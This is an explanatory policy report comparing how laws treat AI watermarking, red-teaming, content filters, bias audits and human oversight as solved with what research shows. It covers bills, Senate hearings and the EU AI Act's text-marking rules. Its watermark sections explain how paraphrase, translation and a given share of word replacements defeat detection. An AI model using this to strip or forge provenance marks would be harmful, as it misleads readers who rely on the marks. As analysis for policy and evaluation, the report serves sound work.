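# AI safety techniques that lawmakers treat as solved, compared with the research

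## What it means for a law to treat a technique as solved

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often require a particular technical safeguard. Some require the makers of AI systems to watermark the text, pictures or sound their systems produce by embedding a pattern that software can detect. Others call for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, or for content filters, which block or change prohibited requests and answers. New York City requires a bias audit, a test of whether a decision tool treats groups of people differently, for some hiring software. European law requires human oversight of some automated decisions, so that a person can check or overrule the machine. Researchers have tested all of these safeguards, and how well each one performs depends heavily on the test conditions, which laws seldom specify.

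Watermarks are a simple example. California's SB 1000, a September 2026 statute, requires a hidden mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). According to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, a complete rewrite removes the text watermark the company is introducing. The two do not directly conflict, because SB 1000 covers images, audio and video but not text, and applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. Anthropic is adding its mark to comply with a different law, the European Union's AI Act. Even so, someone who read only the statute would expect a watermark to withstand much more than Anthropic's explanation suggests.

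Lawmakers treat a technique as solved when they rely on it without requiring a level of performance or providing for its failure. They could, for example, require a detector to recognise a set share of marked images after compression. They could provide for failure with a second safeguard, a duty to repair, or a right of appeal for people the tool has wronged. A law with either kind of provision may still be bad, but its drafters have accounted for the fact that the technique sometimes fails.

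In July 2026, European lawmakers banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The recitals (the numbered paragraphs that give a European law's reasons) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deal with systems that were not built for this purpose but could foreseeably serve it. They list content filters and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests, among the possible safeguards. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, a phrase that sets no numerical threshold. The drafters plainly expected users to get round the safeguards, because they required suppliers to take reasonable corrective measures when that happens.

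### Bills, statutes, codes and standards

A level that is missing from one legal text may sit in another, because rules on AI come in layers.

A bill is good evidence of what its sponsor believed or wished to signal, but it doesn't bind firms unless it becomes law, and most bills don't. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 bills and laws on the disclosure of AI content, nearly all of them American, from the three years to January 2025. Seven had become law, and most of the others had lapsed when the legislative session ended.

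A statute is a bill that has passed, and authorities can enforce it. The EU's nearest counterpart is a regulation, such as the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state.

The AI Act, in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers (the bodies that supply an AI system under their own name) to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, but leaves the method open. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the article requires its roughly 190 signatories to use both digitally signed metadata (signed information attached to a file) and an imperceptible watermark, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Signing the code does not establish that a firm has obeyed the Act. The European Union's July regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and as giving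 no presumption of conformity.

That presumption comes from a technical standard, a specification written by a standards body, often with a test method and a pass mark. When a firm meets a harmonised standard, one the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose, authorities start by assuming that the firm complies with the matching part of the law. The figure for robustness (how well a technique keeps working when content or inputs change), if there is one, will usually be in the technical standard.

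The lack of a numerical threshold in a statute is little evidence that the law treats a technique as solved. That claim is true only if the codes and standards under the statute also set no required level.

### Four ways a law can rely on a technique

The plainest way for a law to treat a technique as solved is to name it, and this is also where a mistaken belief is easiest to spot. Ohio's S 217, a bill that did not pass, would have required model providers to put a "distinctive watermark" on any content their models produced. Fábrega and colleagues found that five of the bills in the collection use the word "watermark" without defining it. A text watermark works by nudging choices between words that would serve equally well, and some outputs offer no such choices. A request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, for example, has only one correct answer. A duty to mark every output is therefore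 impossible to meet if a court reads it literally. The Ohio sponsors foresaw that people might remove the watermark, and would have penalised removal for the purpose of concealment. Their error, if it was one, was to suppose that every output could be marked. A law can name a technique without making this error. The European code also names watermarks, but pairs them with signed metadata, so that a file which loses one may keep the other.

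Lawmakers can instead demand a result "as far as this is technically feasible", the phrase in Article 50, which also allows for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. People who write such a clause know that the technique has limits. The findings in SB 1000 even describe provenance technology, the tools for recording where content came from, as "still developing". But nobody can tell what the clause requires. Fábrega and colleagues argue that it sets a moving target and presumes a single scale of robustness, when no such scale exists. One image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another survives compression but not cropping, and neither is stronger overall. The clause also excuses a provider whose mark fails for lack of better technology, without protecting the reader who relied on that mark.

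Leaving the required level to a standards body is ordinary legislative practice. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) sharply criticize watermarking mandates in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, but they accept this practice and give two American precedents. The Americans with Disabilities Act names no web standard, but its implementing rules refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollutant limits instead of setting them itself. They object that no statute, rule or standard yet defines watermark robustness in numbers, so each provider tests with its own methods. A law that delegates the level treats a technique as solved when the duty takes effect before the standard exists.

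The EU has handled that problem differently for two sets of duties. The July regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were late. Those duties now begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to mark AI content still began on 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market to comply.

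A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has taken a listed step. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovered the violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counts this provision among the act's safe harbours. The protection is valuable because penalties run up to $200,000 for each violation that a firm cannot cure. The clause sets no quality level for the testing, so on its wording an afternoon's work by one employee would count as much as a month's work by outside specialists.

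The Texas protection does not show that legislators thought red-teaming was reliable. A firm that fears liability for what it finds has a reason not to look, and a legislature can sensibly remove that reason while knowing that testers miss a great deal. The protection covers violations that testing has uncovered, so a firm gets nothing under this clause for a clean result. A rule that protected every firm that had run a test, even for violations the test missed, would be much stronger evidence that legislators wrongly believed red-teaming was reliable.

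### Five questions inside "does it work?"

Lawmakers and engineers can mean different things when they say that a technique works. The claim has at least five possible meanings: the technique is accurate in normal use, it survives ordinary edits, it resists deliberate evasion, it covers people who do not comply, or its success reduces the harm the law is aimed at. A technique can do well on one of these and badly on another.

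Accuracy in normal use, meaning on content that nobody has altered, still depends on the text. According to Anthropic, a short passage gives a watermark detector little evidence, and factual prose and computer code carry a sparser mark because they leave fewer free choices of wording. The detector may also flag text that a person wrote and Claude, Anthropic's model, only proofread, formatted or translated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). That result would correctly show that Claude had handled the text, but a teacher would be wrong to treat it as proof that Claude wrote it.

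Accuracy has two sides, the share of real cases that a test catches and the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. What a flag is worth depends on a third quantity, the base rate, or how common real cases are to begin with. Take 10,000 texts, of which 200 are AI-written. A detector catches 99% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 198 AI texts, and it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human ones. Of 296 flags, 98 are wrong, or one in three, although most people would call the detector 99% accurate. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real cases caught and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

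*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*].

If half the texts were AI-written, only one in a hundred of the same detector's flags would be wrong. Because the share of wrong flags depends on how many of the texts are AI-written, an accuracy figure alone is of little use in a hearing or a sales brochure. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want regulators to judge watermarks at very low false positive rates. One target on their proposed scorecard is to catch at least 90% of marked content while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. On the original 10,000 texts, a detector that just met this target would flag 180 AI texts and about 10 human ones, so roughly one flag in nineteen would be wrong. That is a large improvement, but a flag alone would still not be enough to justify punishing a student.

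Ordinary edits are changes people make without trying to evade detection, such as compressing a picture or rewording a paragraph. Nemecek and colleagues ran a small test of them on four watermarking systems from Google and Meta, with five outputs for each kind of content. For text and audio, the detectors recognised 9 of 10 untouched outputs but only 1 of 20 after paraphrasing, summarising, a change of playback speed or added noise. For images and video, they recognised all 10 untouched outputs and 19 of 20 altered ones. The samples are tiny, and the four untouched texts that passed scored 0.520 to 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so almost any drop in score would have made them fail. The results should not be taken as failure rates for commercial products. The difference between kinds of content is harder to dismiss, and a statute that refers to "watermarks" in general does not account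 for it.

Good results on compression and cropping are weak evidence that a watermark will survive deliberate evasion, because an evader picks whichever change does the most damage. Fábrega and colleagues therefore distinguish "honest" from "adversarial" robustness, while the bills they studied refer to robustness only in broad terms. Mathematicians have proved that no watermark can be fully robust against an opponent with unlimited means. Someone may also forge a watermark so that genuine content appears artificial.

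The rule also does not reach everyone. A watermark exists only if the maker of the system adds it, and anyone can run and modify a model that has been released for download. One company's detector does not cover another's output; Anthropic notes that its key cannot be used to tell whether a different AI wrote a text. If half of the 200 AI texts in the example came from a system that adds no mark, the same detector would flag 99 of the 100 marked texts, 98 human texts and, by accident, one of the unmarked AI texts. Although the watermark would work as well as before, the detector would now be wrong in about half of its flags and would miss half of the AI texts.

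Finally, a technique can work as its designers intended and still not reduce the harm. *SB 1000* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names three harms from synthetic content: nonconsensual deepfake pornography, scams and targeted political disinformation. A perfect mark would help much more with some of these than with others. It might lead a voter to discount a fabricated speech, but it would help the target of a scam only if that person checked in time. A pornographic deepfake can seriously harm its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake. Marking only some content may also backfire, since a warning on some misleading content can make people more inclined to believe the rest. Nemecek and colleagues regard this as the strongest objection to relying on watermarks, and propose enforceable standards and published failure modes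 as the remedy. That answer addresses weak watermarks on systems whose makers comply, but it is less convincing for content from makers who add no mark.

These questions take a different form for safeguards other than marks. For a content filter, the counterpart of an ordinary edit is an innocent change of phrasing or language. For a bias audit, it is a new pool of applicants, and an employer might evade the audit by choosing which data to give the auditor. For human oversight, accuracy in normal use means how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes without overturning its correct decisions, and a full caseload is the ordinary pressure that may weaken the safeguard. Base rates also matter here. If a system errs in only 2 cases in 100, a reviewer who wrongly overturns even a small share of the other 98 can introduce as many errors as they remove.

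## What bills and hearings assume about these techniques

Few surveys have asked legislators about AI, and the existing ones reveal little about particular techniques. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, about 2%. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. About 45% would support a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. But a legislator could back such a law because they think risk assessments work, or because they think a weak check is better than none. Legislators interested in AI were also probably more likely to reply.

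Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on a newer, even smaller poll, in which 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered six questions in March 2026. Most said they used AI in their legislative work, but there was still confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. The evidence of what lawmakers believe about watermarks or red-teaming therefore comes mainly from what they write and say in public.

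### What 43 bills and laws require

Fábrega and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on wording, although it covers only the marking and labelling of AI content. They searched three trackers of American bills, the EU's official repositories and several government bodies' websites for documents published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025. They found 49 relevant documents, of which 36 were bills that failed, seven were enacted laws, and six were other texts such as agency guidance and parliamentary briefings. Of the 43 bills and laws, 32 came from American states, ten came from Congress, and one was the EU's AI Act.

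Two of the researchers first worked through 31 documents in six rounds, developing 56 codes, or labels for recurring features such as who must disclose the use of AI or which technical properties a text mentions. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then coded the rest separately.

Of the 43 documents, 26 place the duty to disclose on people who use AI, most often in political advertising. These rules usually require a visible label, which needs no special technology. The 14 documents that put the duty on providers show more about technical assumptions. All 14 cover whatever a model produces, with no exception for outputs that cannot hold a mark. Some bills also require more information than a mark can carry. Eight require the disclosure to identify the model, and four require details such as the date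 and time of creation, but a text watermark typically holds only a few bits. Colorado's H 1147, one of the seven enacted laws, requires users to embed such details in a file's metadata, which Fábrega and colleagues doubt most users have the skill to do.

Ten of the 43 documents mention robustness, always in general terms. An Illinois bill, for example, calls for a disclosure that is "permanent or unable to be easily removed". None of the documents mentions any other technical property, such as the false positive rate or resistance to forgery. Some drafters made the result they hoped for part of the definition. A Vermont bill defines a watermark as "reasonably difficult to remove", so a mark that is easy to remove would not qualify as a watermark.

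The drafters also rarely considered how anyone would find a hidden mark. Of the 14 bills that require one, only two, both from California, acknowledge a detection process. Read literally, the other 12 would allow a provider to comply with a mark that nobody could detect. McCormack, the head of a watermarking company, had told senators in a statement to one of the Senate's AI forums that a watermark without detection "has no value". The point is hard to dispute, though McCormack has an obvious commercial interest in the subject.

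These gaps may reflect more than brevity. Six of the bills do not define AI, and their drafters may have left out error rates for the same reason, but legislators were far more exact about what they could see. Of the 28 bills that require a visible or audible disclosure, 24 regulate its appearance or placement. One Pennsylvania bill specifies a mark that covers 30% of the content at a minimum opacity of 50%. Drafters could have been as specific about detection if they had known what to ask for.

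Seven bills forbid people to remove disclosures, which suggests that their drafters know marks can be removed. Most of these drafters seem to have overlooked accidental loss. Compressing a picture or tidying the spacing in a text can destroy a watermark, but only the Ohio bill limits its ban to people who mean to conceal that AI produced the content. Under the other six, people who compress a photograph could be breaking the law, as could researchers who remove marks to study their weaknesses.

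The study leaves out China, South Korea and Latin America, which all have relevant rules or proposals. Its end date excludes California's AB 853 and SB 1000 and the European code of practice. It counts each document once, whether a single sponsor wrote it or a whole legislature passed it. Since 36 of the 43 failed, the totals mostly reflect what sponsors proposed, and a committee might have corrected some of the errors before a bill became law.

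### What senators heard

In hearings, lawmakers were often less certain than the text of the bills suggests. At a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on transparency in AI on 12 September 2023, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses what the federal role in identifying deepfakes should be, according to an extract published by the full committee. She mentioned "a system of a watermark" as something others had proposed, alongside a warning system modelled on Amber Alerts, the public notices about abducted children.

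*Senate Hearing 118-600* records that U.S. Senator Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill against fraudulent AI content in political advertising. She said the worst of this content would cause complete confusion "regardless of whether it is labeled or not", and she wanted a different remedy for it. She relied on disclaimers and watermarks only for milder cases, where they seemed likely to be enough.

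The most confident proposal came from an expert witness, Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he urged Congress to require every AI model that produces content, "open source or otherwise", to watermark it, and to require a tool that detects the mark. This plan at least includes detection, but it is hard to apply to open models, which anyone can download and alter. Fábrega and colleagues know of no watermark for such models that a user could not trivially remove, and report that researchers do not know whether one is possible.

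Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, gave the same senators a much more cautious account. He warned in his written statement that visible watermarks are "often easily cropped, scaled out, masked or removed", and that small developers might be unable to build reliable hidden ones. He added that detection software often needed an expert to interpret its results, and that public use of it had already increased doubt about genuine footage. He still favoured marking content, but with signed metadata combined with visible or hidden marks. Senators could therefore have cited expert testimony from the hearing either to support a watermark mandate or to question one.

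David Doermann testified at a House hearing in November 2023 that deepfake detection software was not reliable enough to be the sole solution, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

Watermarks would not prevent some of the harms that senators described. Cantwell told the September hearing about a family in Washington State who received a call in what sounded like their daughter's voice. The scammer said that she had been in a car accident and that a man would harm her unless they wired $10,000. A watermark in the cloned voice would have helped only if the scammer's software added one, it survived the phone line, and something at the family's end checked for it during the call. Labelling was nevertheless on the agenda at the same subcommittee's November 2024 hearing on AI-enabled scams, transcribed in Hendrix (2024), *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud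 and Scams*.

Witnesses again made the strongest promises about audits and assessments. Krishnan proposed validation reports for AI in fields such as recruiting and criminal justice. Like a product-safety laboratory's report, these would "objectively assess the risk and performance" of a system. Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software industry group, suggested that developers could check their training data to keep the risk of bias "as low as possible". Rob Strayer, who spoke for another industry group, objected that without specific standards for measuring risk in models, "it will not be possible to implement regulations effectively". Companies that hope to postpone regulation have a reason to say this, but Krishnan's plan also depended on standards, which Krishnan asked Congress to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write.

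The White House also combined red-teaming and watermarking in the voluntary commitments it obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to develop mechanisms such as watermarks. Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the September hearing, counted the commitments among several "encouraging steps" and said that more remained to be done. Voluntary commitments are weak evidence that a government believes a technique works, because it risks little if the technique disappoints.

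### An inventory of missing tools

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) ask what regulators would need and what engineers can supply. They sort the needs into six capacities: assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning legal goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the industry as a whole. They pose more than 80 research questions, examining each capacity across data, computing hardware, models, and systems in use.

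Red-teaming belongs to the first capacity. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers of the largest models to share red-team results with the US government. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, including adversarial testing. According to Reuel and colleagues, assessment of such models is "more an art than a science", partly because nobody can try every input. Even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, accepts about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe, so testers must choose which inputs to try. If they find nothing, the model may lack the harmful ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. A behavioural test can therefore establish only a minimum for the harm a model can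 do.

Red-teaming under the executive order supplied information, which is useful even when incomplete. The duty in Article 55 is more demanding because it presupposes standardised protocols, and as of 2024 researchers had not settled how to test comprehensively.

A basic difficulty with audits is confirming that the system in use is the one the auditor examined, since companies may update their systems more often than auditors inspect them. Cryptographic proofs could confirm this without revealing the model's inner workings, but they require too much computation for large models. Auditors also need access that developers often refuse. Simple numerical measures of fairness capture only part of a system's effect on different communities. Reuel and colleagues ask how a regulator could make sure that a content filter is attached to a model once the model is in use. Their inventory leaves out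 organisational processes, so it largely excludes human reviewers.

They are harshest about marking, calling the requirements in Article 50 and similar rules for detecting AI-generated content "currently unrealizable". That overstates what the law requires. The research they cite shows that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can survive every attack, but Article 50 does not require one that does. They also wrote before Anthropic began to watermark text under that article. Their verdict is fair if it means that no tool can reliably identify AI content from every source.

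An open problem lacks a full solution, but a partial solution may still be worth requiring. Reuel and colleagues take no position on which policies governments should adopt, and they call their list incomplete. The list shows where a law needs to plan for failure, but it is a much weaker argument against having the law.

### Did the drafters know the limits?

Lawmakers may write "technically feasible" because they know that the techniques are imperfect. Six of the ten documents that mention robustness include such a phrase. Fábrega and colleagues also found that official advice was often frank. In 2023, two European Parliament briefings warned that paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, that detectors wrongly flag human work, and that an attacker can make human text look AI-generated. The Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act the following year. In the United States, NIST listed the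 drawbacks of five kinds of hidden watermark and noted that users can more easily bypass the filters that come with open-source image generators.

Idaho is a clearer case because its legislators changed a bill after hearing objections. The 2019 bill covered software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial, and its first version required proof that such tools were "free of bias". Jacobson and colleagues report that people disputed whether anyone could validate this. One supporter, the director of a bail industry group, told the committee that transparency mattered most, "Regardless if you can come up with some solution to racial bias". The legislature dropped the proof of fairness, kept the requirement to open the tools to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously. Doubts about feasibility were one reason for the change, but some opponents also denied that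 there was any racial bias to correct, and transparency was easier for both parties to support.

An Illinois law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent when using AI to review video interviews. Representative Flowers probably did not expect this safeguard to solve the problem, having argued that notice alone might fail to prevent discrimination and might give employers cover to use the software.

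Lawmakers may also mandate a technique in order to improve it. Fábrega and colleagues point out that AI companies have little commercial reason to mark their output, so the technology may develop slowly unless governments demand it. A bill's sponsor could ask for a robust watermark in 2024, knowing that none existed but hoping that one would by 2027.

These explanations account for the feasibility clauses better than for what the bills omit. To write "technically feasible", a drafter needs only a general sense that technology has limits. Someone who had absorbed the European briefings would also have asked who could read the mark, and what would happen to a person whose work a detector wrongly flagged. Of the 14 bills that put the duty on providers, six also require an agency to develop standards, and two others, both Californian, mention detection. The remaining six do neither. The briefings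 also show what an institution's staff knew, and members may never have read them. Most drafters probably understood that people could remove marks, but far fewer seem to have thought about detection or false positives.

The table applies this reasoning to all six techniques. An assumption is strong where the text treats the technique as solved, moderate where the text includes some limit or leaves the level to others, and weak where the text provides for failure or gives no credit for a clean test.

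| Technique | Law or bill | Wording or duty | Strength of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Ohio S 217 (failed) | A "distinctive watermark" on any content a model produces | Strong: every output must carry a mark |
| Hidden mark in images, audio and video | California S 942 (2024) | "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible" | Moderate: requires a detection tool but sets no level of robustness |
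| Machine-readable marking, including text | EU AI Act, Article 50 | "as far as this is technically feasible" | Moderate: leaves the level to codes and standards |
| Red-teaming | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing under standardised protocols | Moderate: presupposes that adequate protocols exist |
| Red-teaming | Texas H.B. 149 | Protection for violations a firm discovers through "adversarial testing or red-team testing" | Weak: a clean result earns nothing under this clause |
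| Content filter | EU Regulation 2026/1744 | Safeguards must prevent banned images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood | Weak: suppliers must act when users get round the safeguards |
| Bias test | Idaho HB 118, first version | Proof that a tool is "free of bias" | Strong: legislators later removed it |
| Bias audit | New York City's hiring law | An audit of some hiring software | Moderate: measures differences between groups but sets no maximum |
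| Human oversight | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A person must be able to monitor and overrule the system | Moderate: sets no rate at which reviewers must catch errors |

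## Marking AI-written text under the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video and make them detectable as such. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Text is especially hard to mark. An image file can hold signed metadata as well as a watermark, but when someone pastes a paragraph into an email, only the words remain, and anyone can change them.

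The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Article 50 exempts systems that only help with standard editing. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines also leave out short outputs such as captions, source code and AI translations, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Other paragraphs of the article require organisations that use an AI system in their work (deployers) to label some published AI text unless a person has reviewed it.

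### What the code of practice adds

The Act does not define "effective", "robust" or "reliable" numerically. Firms therefore look to the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. A firm that does not sign the code must show with its own evidence that its methods satisfy the article. It may also have to compare its measures with the code and answer extra requests from the authorities, according to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026).

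The code usually calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, but free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must also provide a detector, in principle free of charge, and make watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. They could do this through a shared service for several providers, or through a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. Without interoperability, a reader would have to try each provider's detector in turn.

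Signatories must test their text watermarks against deliberate attacks and ordinary edits, including synonym substitution, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. The code sets no numerical standard for effectiveness. According to the law firm PLMJ, a solution counts as effective if people can access and understand the detection result. The 200-token threshold sets only the length at which marking becomes mandatory. A detector may well fail on a text of that length, and the code acknowledges that results for free-form text can be unreliable.

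### From candidate words to a statistical test

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" or "grey" would fit about equally well. A watermark leaves a hidden pattern in choices like this one.

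In the green-list method, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word before it generates each new word, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green part and a red part. The split looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes from word to word. The software then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but over a long passage green words appear more often than they would by chance. Someone with the key can test a text without the model or the prompt by rebuilding the list for every position and counting the green words.

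Suppose the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary. In an unmarked text of *T* words, about γ*T* will be green by luck. If a text contains *g* green words, the test score is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Take γ = 0.5 and a text with 130 green words out of 200. Then *z* is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.2, and on the usual normal approximation only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score as high.

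A 60-word passage with the same rate has 39 green words and a *z* of only 2.3, which about one unmarked text in 100 would reach. If someone rewords the 200-word text and removes half of the excess, leaving 115 green words, the score drops to 2.1, which about one unmarked text in 60 would reach. A detector that requires a *z* of 4 would miss both passages, although both contain a watermark. The score grows only with the square root of length, so a text that has lost half its excess must be four times as long to score the same as before.

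Rewording also removes a larger share of the evidence than the share of words it changes. Each list depends on the *h* words before it, so changing a word spoils the evidence from the words that follow as well as its own. Delbianco and colleagues show that if an editor replaces a share δ of the words, chosen at random, the excess shrinks to (1 − δ)^(*h*+1) of its original size. If the lists depend on one preceding word, replacing 29% of the words halves the excess. If they depend on four, replacing 13% is enough.

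### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding tokens. It runs a small tournament between candidate words instead of favouring a green list. Suppose the model is finishing the weather sentence, and the software draws four candidates from the model's probabilities: grey, overcast, grey again and windy. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens give each word a new score of 0 or 1. In the first round grey and windy score 1 and overcast scores 0, so grey beats overcast. The other match, between grey and windy, is a tie, and windy wins by a random draw. In the second round grey scores 0 and windy scores 1, so the model writes "windy".

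The detector recomputes the scores of the words in the text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text. It is higher for marked text because words with a score of 1 tend to win their matches.

The strength of this signal depends on how much choice the model had. For a single round between two candidates, the chance that the winner scores 1 is

1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4,

where *C* is the chance that two independent draws produce the same word. If the model is evenly split between two words, *C* is 0.5 and the winner scores 1 in 62.5% of cases. If it gives one of them a probability of 90%, the figure falls to 54.5%. If it is certain of the next word, both candidates are the same, the figure is 50%, and the watermark leaves no trace. This is why mathematics and computer code are so hard to mark.

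A green list makes some words more common than they would be without the watermark, whereas a tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Text watermarked with a tournament should therefore read as well as unwatermarked text. Google tested this on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Aaronson traces the method back to a scheme he proposed while working at OpenAI in 2022.

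Without a watermark, a detector must rely on differences between human and machine style. Delbianco and colleagues cite a proven limit on how well any such detector can perform. Let *d* be the distance between human and machine writing, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. The chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human text is at most 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2. At a distance of 0.3 the limit is about 76%, and it falls towards 50%, which is no better than guessing, as models write more like people. A watermark adds an artificial difference between the two kinds of text, which lasts until someone edits the text.

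### How much evidence is left at 200 tokens

Delbianco and colleagues simulated a one-round tournament to see how the code's threshold would work in practice. Their detector could report that the evidence supported a watermark, did not support one, or was inconclusive. They allowed it to wrongly find a watermark in 1% of unmarked texts and to wrongly rule one out in 10% of marked texts. After they replaced a tenth of the tokens at random, the detector found support for a watermark in 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it found support in 90%.

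These figures show that a provider can comply with the code by marking a 200-token text and still be unable to tell afterwards whether the text carries the mark. They cannot be used to predict how well Claude's or Gemini's watermark performs, because the simulation used one round where SynthID-Text uses several, and artificial word probabilities instead of real prose.

A provider could also easily make the mistake of setting its detector's cut-offs using only unedited text. When the researchers did this in the simulation and then tested the detector on texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, the share of watermarked texts it wrongly reported as having no watermark rose from about 10% to between 80% and 99.8%. A provider can avoid this error with little extra work by calibrating on edited text and reporting doubtful cases as inconclusive.

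### The Commission's own study

The European Commission ordered three technical studies to inform the code, including one on text (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) compares five approaches: watermarks, metadata, marks built into the model itself, logs of what a system has produced, and detection software that needs no mark. Puccetti concludes that the approaches come close to meeting each of the Act's requirements individually, but that no single approach meets them all.

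The main difficulty is that robustness conflicts with protection against forgery. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can make a text harmful while the watermark still attributes it to the provider. In the green-list example, replacing two of the 200 words would lower the expected *z* only from 4.24 to 4.16, yet two words can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. A digital signature prevents this, because any change to the signed text invalidates the signature, but people can remove it. Using both a watermark and a signature does not fully solve the problem, because the altered text still carries the watermark after the signature is removed.

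The code allows free-form text to carry only a watermark. This exception is reasonable, since such text has nowhere to put the signature, but it leaves pasted text with no protection against this kind of misattribution. Drafters who ask only for more robust watermarks could make the problem worse.

Puccetti nevertheless calls current techniques "effective, robust and reliable although they still suffer from few weaknesses", and recommends watermarks for general-purpose text, with metadata where the format allows. Puccetti also proposes a central service where anyone could check a text against the detectors of all participating providers. The favourable assessment is hard to reconcile with the finding that no approach meets every requirement, unless "robust" means robust enough to be worth having. Article 50 permits that reading because it requires only what is feasible, but a teacher or judge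 who read only the assessment could place far too much confidence in these techniques.

### Claude and ChatGPT begin to mark their text

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the code's roughly 190 signatories, but they have applied it very differently. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists older models as well as new ones, though the watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models when a customer changes certain settings. According to the same page, a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". Heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can remove the watermark.

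The Commission's guidelines do not require translations to be marked, but Anthropic marks them too because Claude chooses every word. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the published translation will be marked even though all the ideas are the researcher's.

According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, by August 2024 OpenAI had had a watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. BTW Media reported that a spokesperson was also concerned that bad actors could get round the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in waiting, but both of the spokesperson's concerns were legitimate, and the translation example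 shows why the second still is.

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Elsewhere, only business customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark. An article written with ChatGPT in Canada and sent to a French newspaper will therefore usually have no OpenAI watermark.

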